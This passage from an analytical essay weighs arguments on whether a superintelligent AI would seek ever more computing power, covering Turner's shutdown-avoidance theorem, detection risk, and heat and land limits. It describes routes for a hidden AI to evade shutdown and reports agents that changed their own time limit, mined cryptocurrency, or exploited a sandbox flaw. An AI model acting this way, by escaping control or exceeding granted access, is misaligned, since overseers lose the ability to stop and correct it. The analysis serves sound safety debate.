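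A bounded utility function may limit an agent's acquisition of computing power less than Thorstad hopes. Three of the four benefits in the table above have an upper bound, yet when V/c is one million, the best amount of computing power for those three ranges from 14 to 6,300 units. How quickly a benefit approaches its limit matters as much as whether it has one.

In the example with rows of cells, Thorstad observes that designers could give the region where people live a high weight. This would stop the agent from draining the region, but the agent would still replace the people's pattern, 1010, with as many 1s as it could. The people would need an agent that valued their pattern. Thorstad thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares haven't shown that designers would fail to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal that would last into superintelligence.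 The mathematics can't settle this disagreement, because it takes the agent's goals as given.

Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, across all the ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among possible states of the world, moves that keep more states within reach are usually better. Shutdown leaves the agent only one state, so avoiding it is better under most arrangements. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

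Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would behave this way, Thorstad argues, people could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. If they wouldn't, counting arrangements of rewards is a poor way to predict what agents will do. This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which depends on what an agent could do with the resources.

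### The risk of losing control of the hardware

A growing system has a control problem of its own, because using more hardware may require it to train successors or hand work to subsystems, some of which could end up with different goals. *Instrumental Convergence* predicts that a superintelligent system will design better versions of itself only to the extent that it can keep them faithful to its own preferences.

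This risk can limit acquisition even if hardware is free. Suppose each unit has a small chance q of causing a failure that destroys everything the system has gained. With logarithmic returns, the expected benefit is:

(1 − q)^C × V ln C

If q is one in a million, the best amount is about 88,000 units. Higher stakes don't change this amount, because raising V raises the possible loss by the same factor. The system could reduce q by having some machines check the others, although the checking would take hardware. If checking reduced q to one in a billion, the best amount would rise to about 56 million units.

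The same calculation applies if q is the chance that people notice the hardware and shut the system down. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025) that companies would find it hard to hide the largest training runs, because the data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. A system that wanted to build data centres in secret would have the same difficulty.

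Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to start small. It could compress its code to run on fewer machines and put a copy in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It could hire people for separate tasks that reveal nothing on their own, and later build self-reproducing factories on the sea floor. The early steps need much less new technology than the factories, so people would have their best chance of stopping the system early, while it still depended on their chips and electricity. But if returns to computing power are logarithmic, the first machines help the most, so even a small hidden stock could be valuable to the system.

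If a system is useful and its owners trust it, they may supply more computers themselves, so the system might not have to hide anything. AI companies have bought more hardware for their models every year because they expect to profit from it.

### Sunlight, land and heat

The more resources a system has elsewhere, the less it gains from taking the Earth's, but it still needs a reason to leave them alone. Yudkowsky considers a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so the system would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap to let that light through. The same share of $170 billion is $77, and somebody with that fortune won't necessarily give a stranger $77.

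If returns are logarithmic and all the energy goes into computing, the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add about 4.5 × 10^-10 × V to the benefit. Even very slight concern for people would outweigh that. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a system would care about people at all, and in a way that kept them alive and free, than about how much computing power it would want.

Some critics expect a system to trade with people instead of taking what they have. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it trades only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. Suppose a farm can sell a system food worth 10 a year, and a data centre on the same land would be worth 100 a year. The system gains more by taking the land, unless it would lose more than the difference in doing so. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, many of which were worth less to their owners than the hay they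 ate once there were cars.

Leaving the Earth alone would be a much larger sacrifice early on, because the system would have no other resources. *Can the AI be satisfied* argues that even a system that wanted only a few solar systems would start with the Earth, and might make it uninhabitable while building its first spacecraft. This seems a better reason for concern than the possibility that the system would want the last billionth of the Sun's light, although it assumes that the system would rather strip the planet than accept a slower start.

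Burning the Earth's plants and animals would give a superintelligent system little energy compared with collecting sunlight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 10^8 joules in living matter and receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day. Burning everything on it would yield only as much energy as the land receives from the sun in about ten days. Solar panels would provide energy for as long as they lasted, so people would have more reason to fear losing land to solar panels than having its plants and animals burned for fuel.

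Heat could also make the planet uninhabitable, since practically all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If computers powered by nuclear fusion released another tenth of that, the surface would have to warm by roughly 7°C to radiate the extra heat, before allowing for effects such as melting ice. This is a rise of about 2.4 per cent in absolute temperature, and the heat a surface radiates increases with the fourth power of that temperature. Solar-powered computers would add much less heat, because they would mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway.

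Releasing that much heat would take about 17 trillion of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would use about 600 times as much power as humanity does now. With logarithmic returns, going from 17 million chips to 17 trillion would help a system about as much as going from 17 to 17 million. Whether it would add those chips depends on how much is at stake, what they would cost, and whether it could put the computers in space instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that machines might be easier to cool and power in space, but they see no reason why a system couldn't use both Earth and space.

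Computers are only one of the things that could make the planet uninhabitable. Soares argues that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could survive very few of the possible transformations.

### What AI agents have done so far

Developers have reported a few cases of AI agents taking more computing resources than they were given. One agent, which ran scientific experiments, reached its time limit and tried to change the limit instead of making its program faster. Another diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency while its developers were training it.

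The first case fits the theory quite well, because the agent sought extra computing power to finish its task. But it wanted only a little more time for one job, and nothing suggests it would have gone on to want more. In the second case, the agent used the processors in a way that could earn money, which isn't evidence that it wanted to think better. Nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs, since developers are more likely to report a striking incident than thousands of ordinary runs.

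A better-known case involves access rather than computing power. OpenAI gave an early version of its o1 model a hacking exercise, but the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a mistake in the setup let it control the machine hosting the exercise. It then started a new copy of the program with a command to reveal the answer. Yudkowsky presents this as an example of how training on hard problems produces persistence, which seems right. But the model used that control to finish the exercise, and there is no sign that it tried to keep it or get more hardware.
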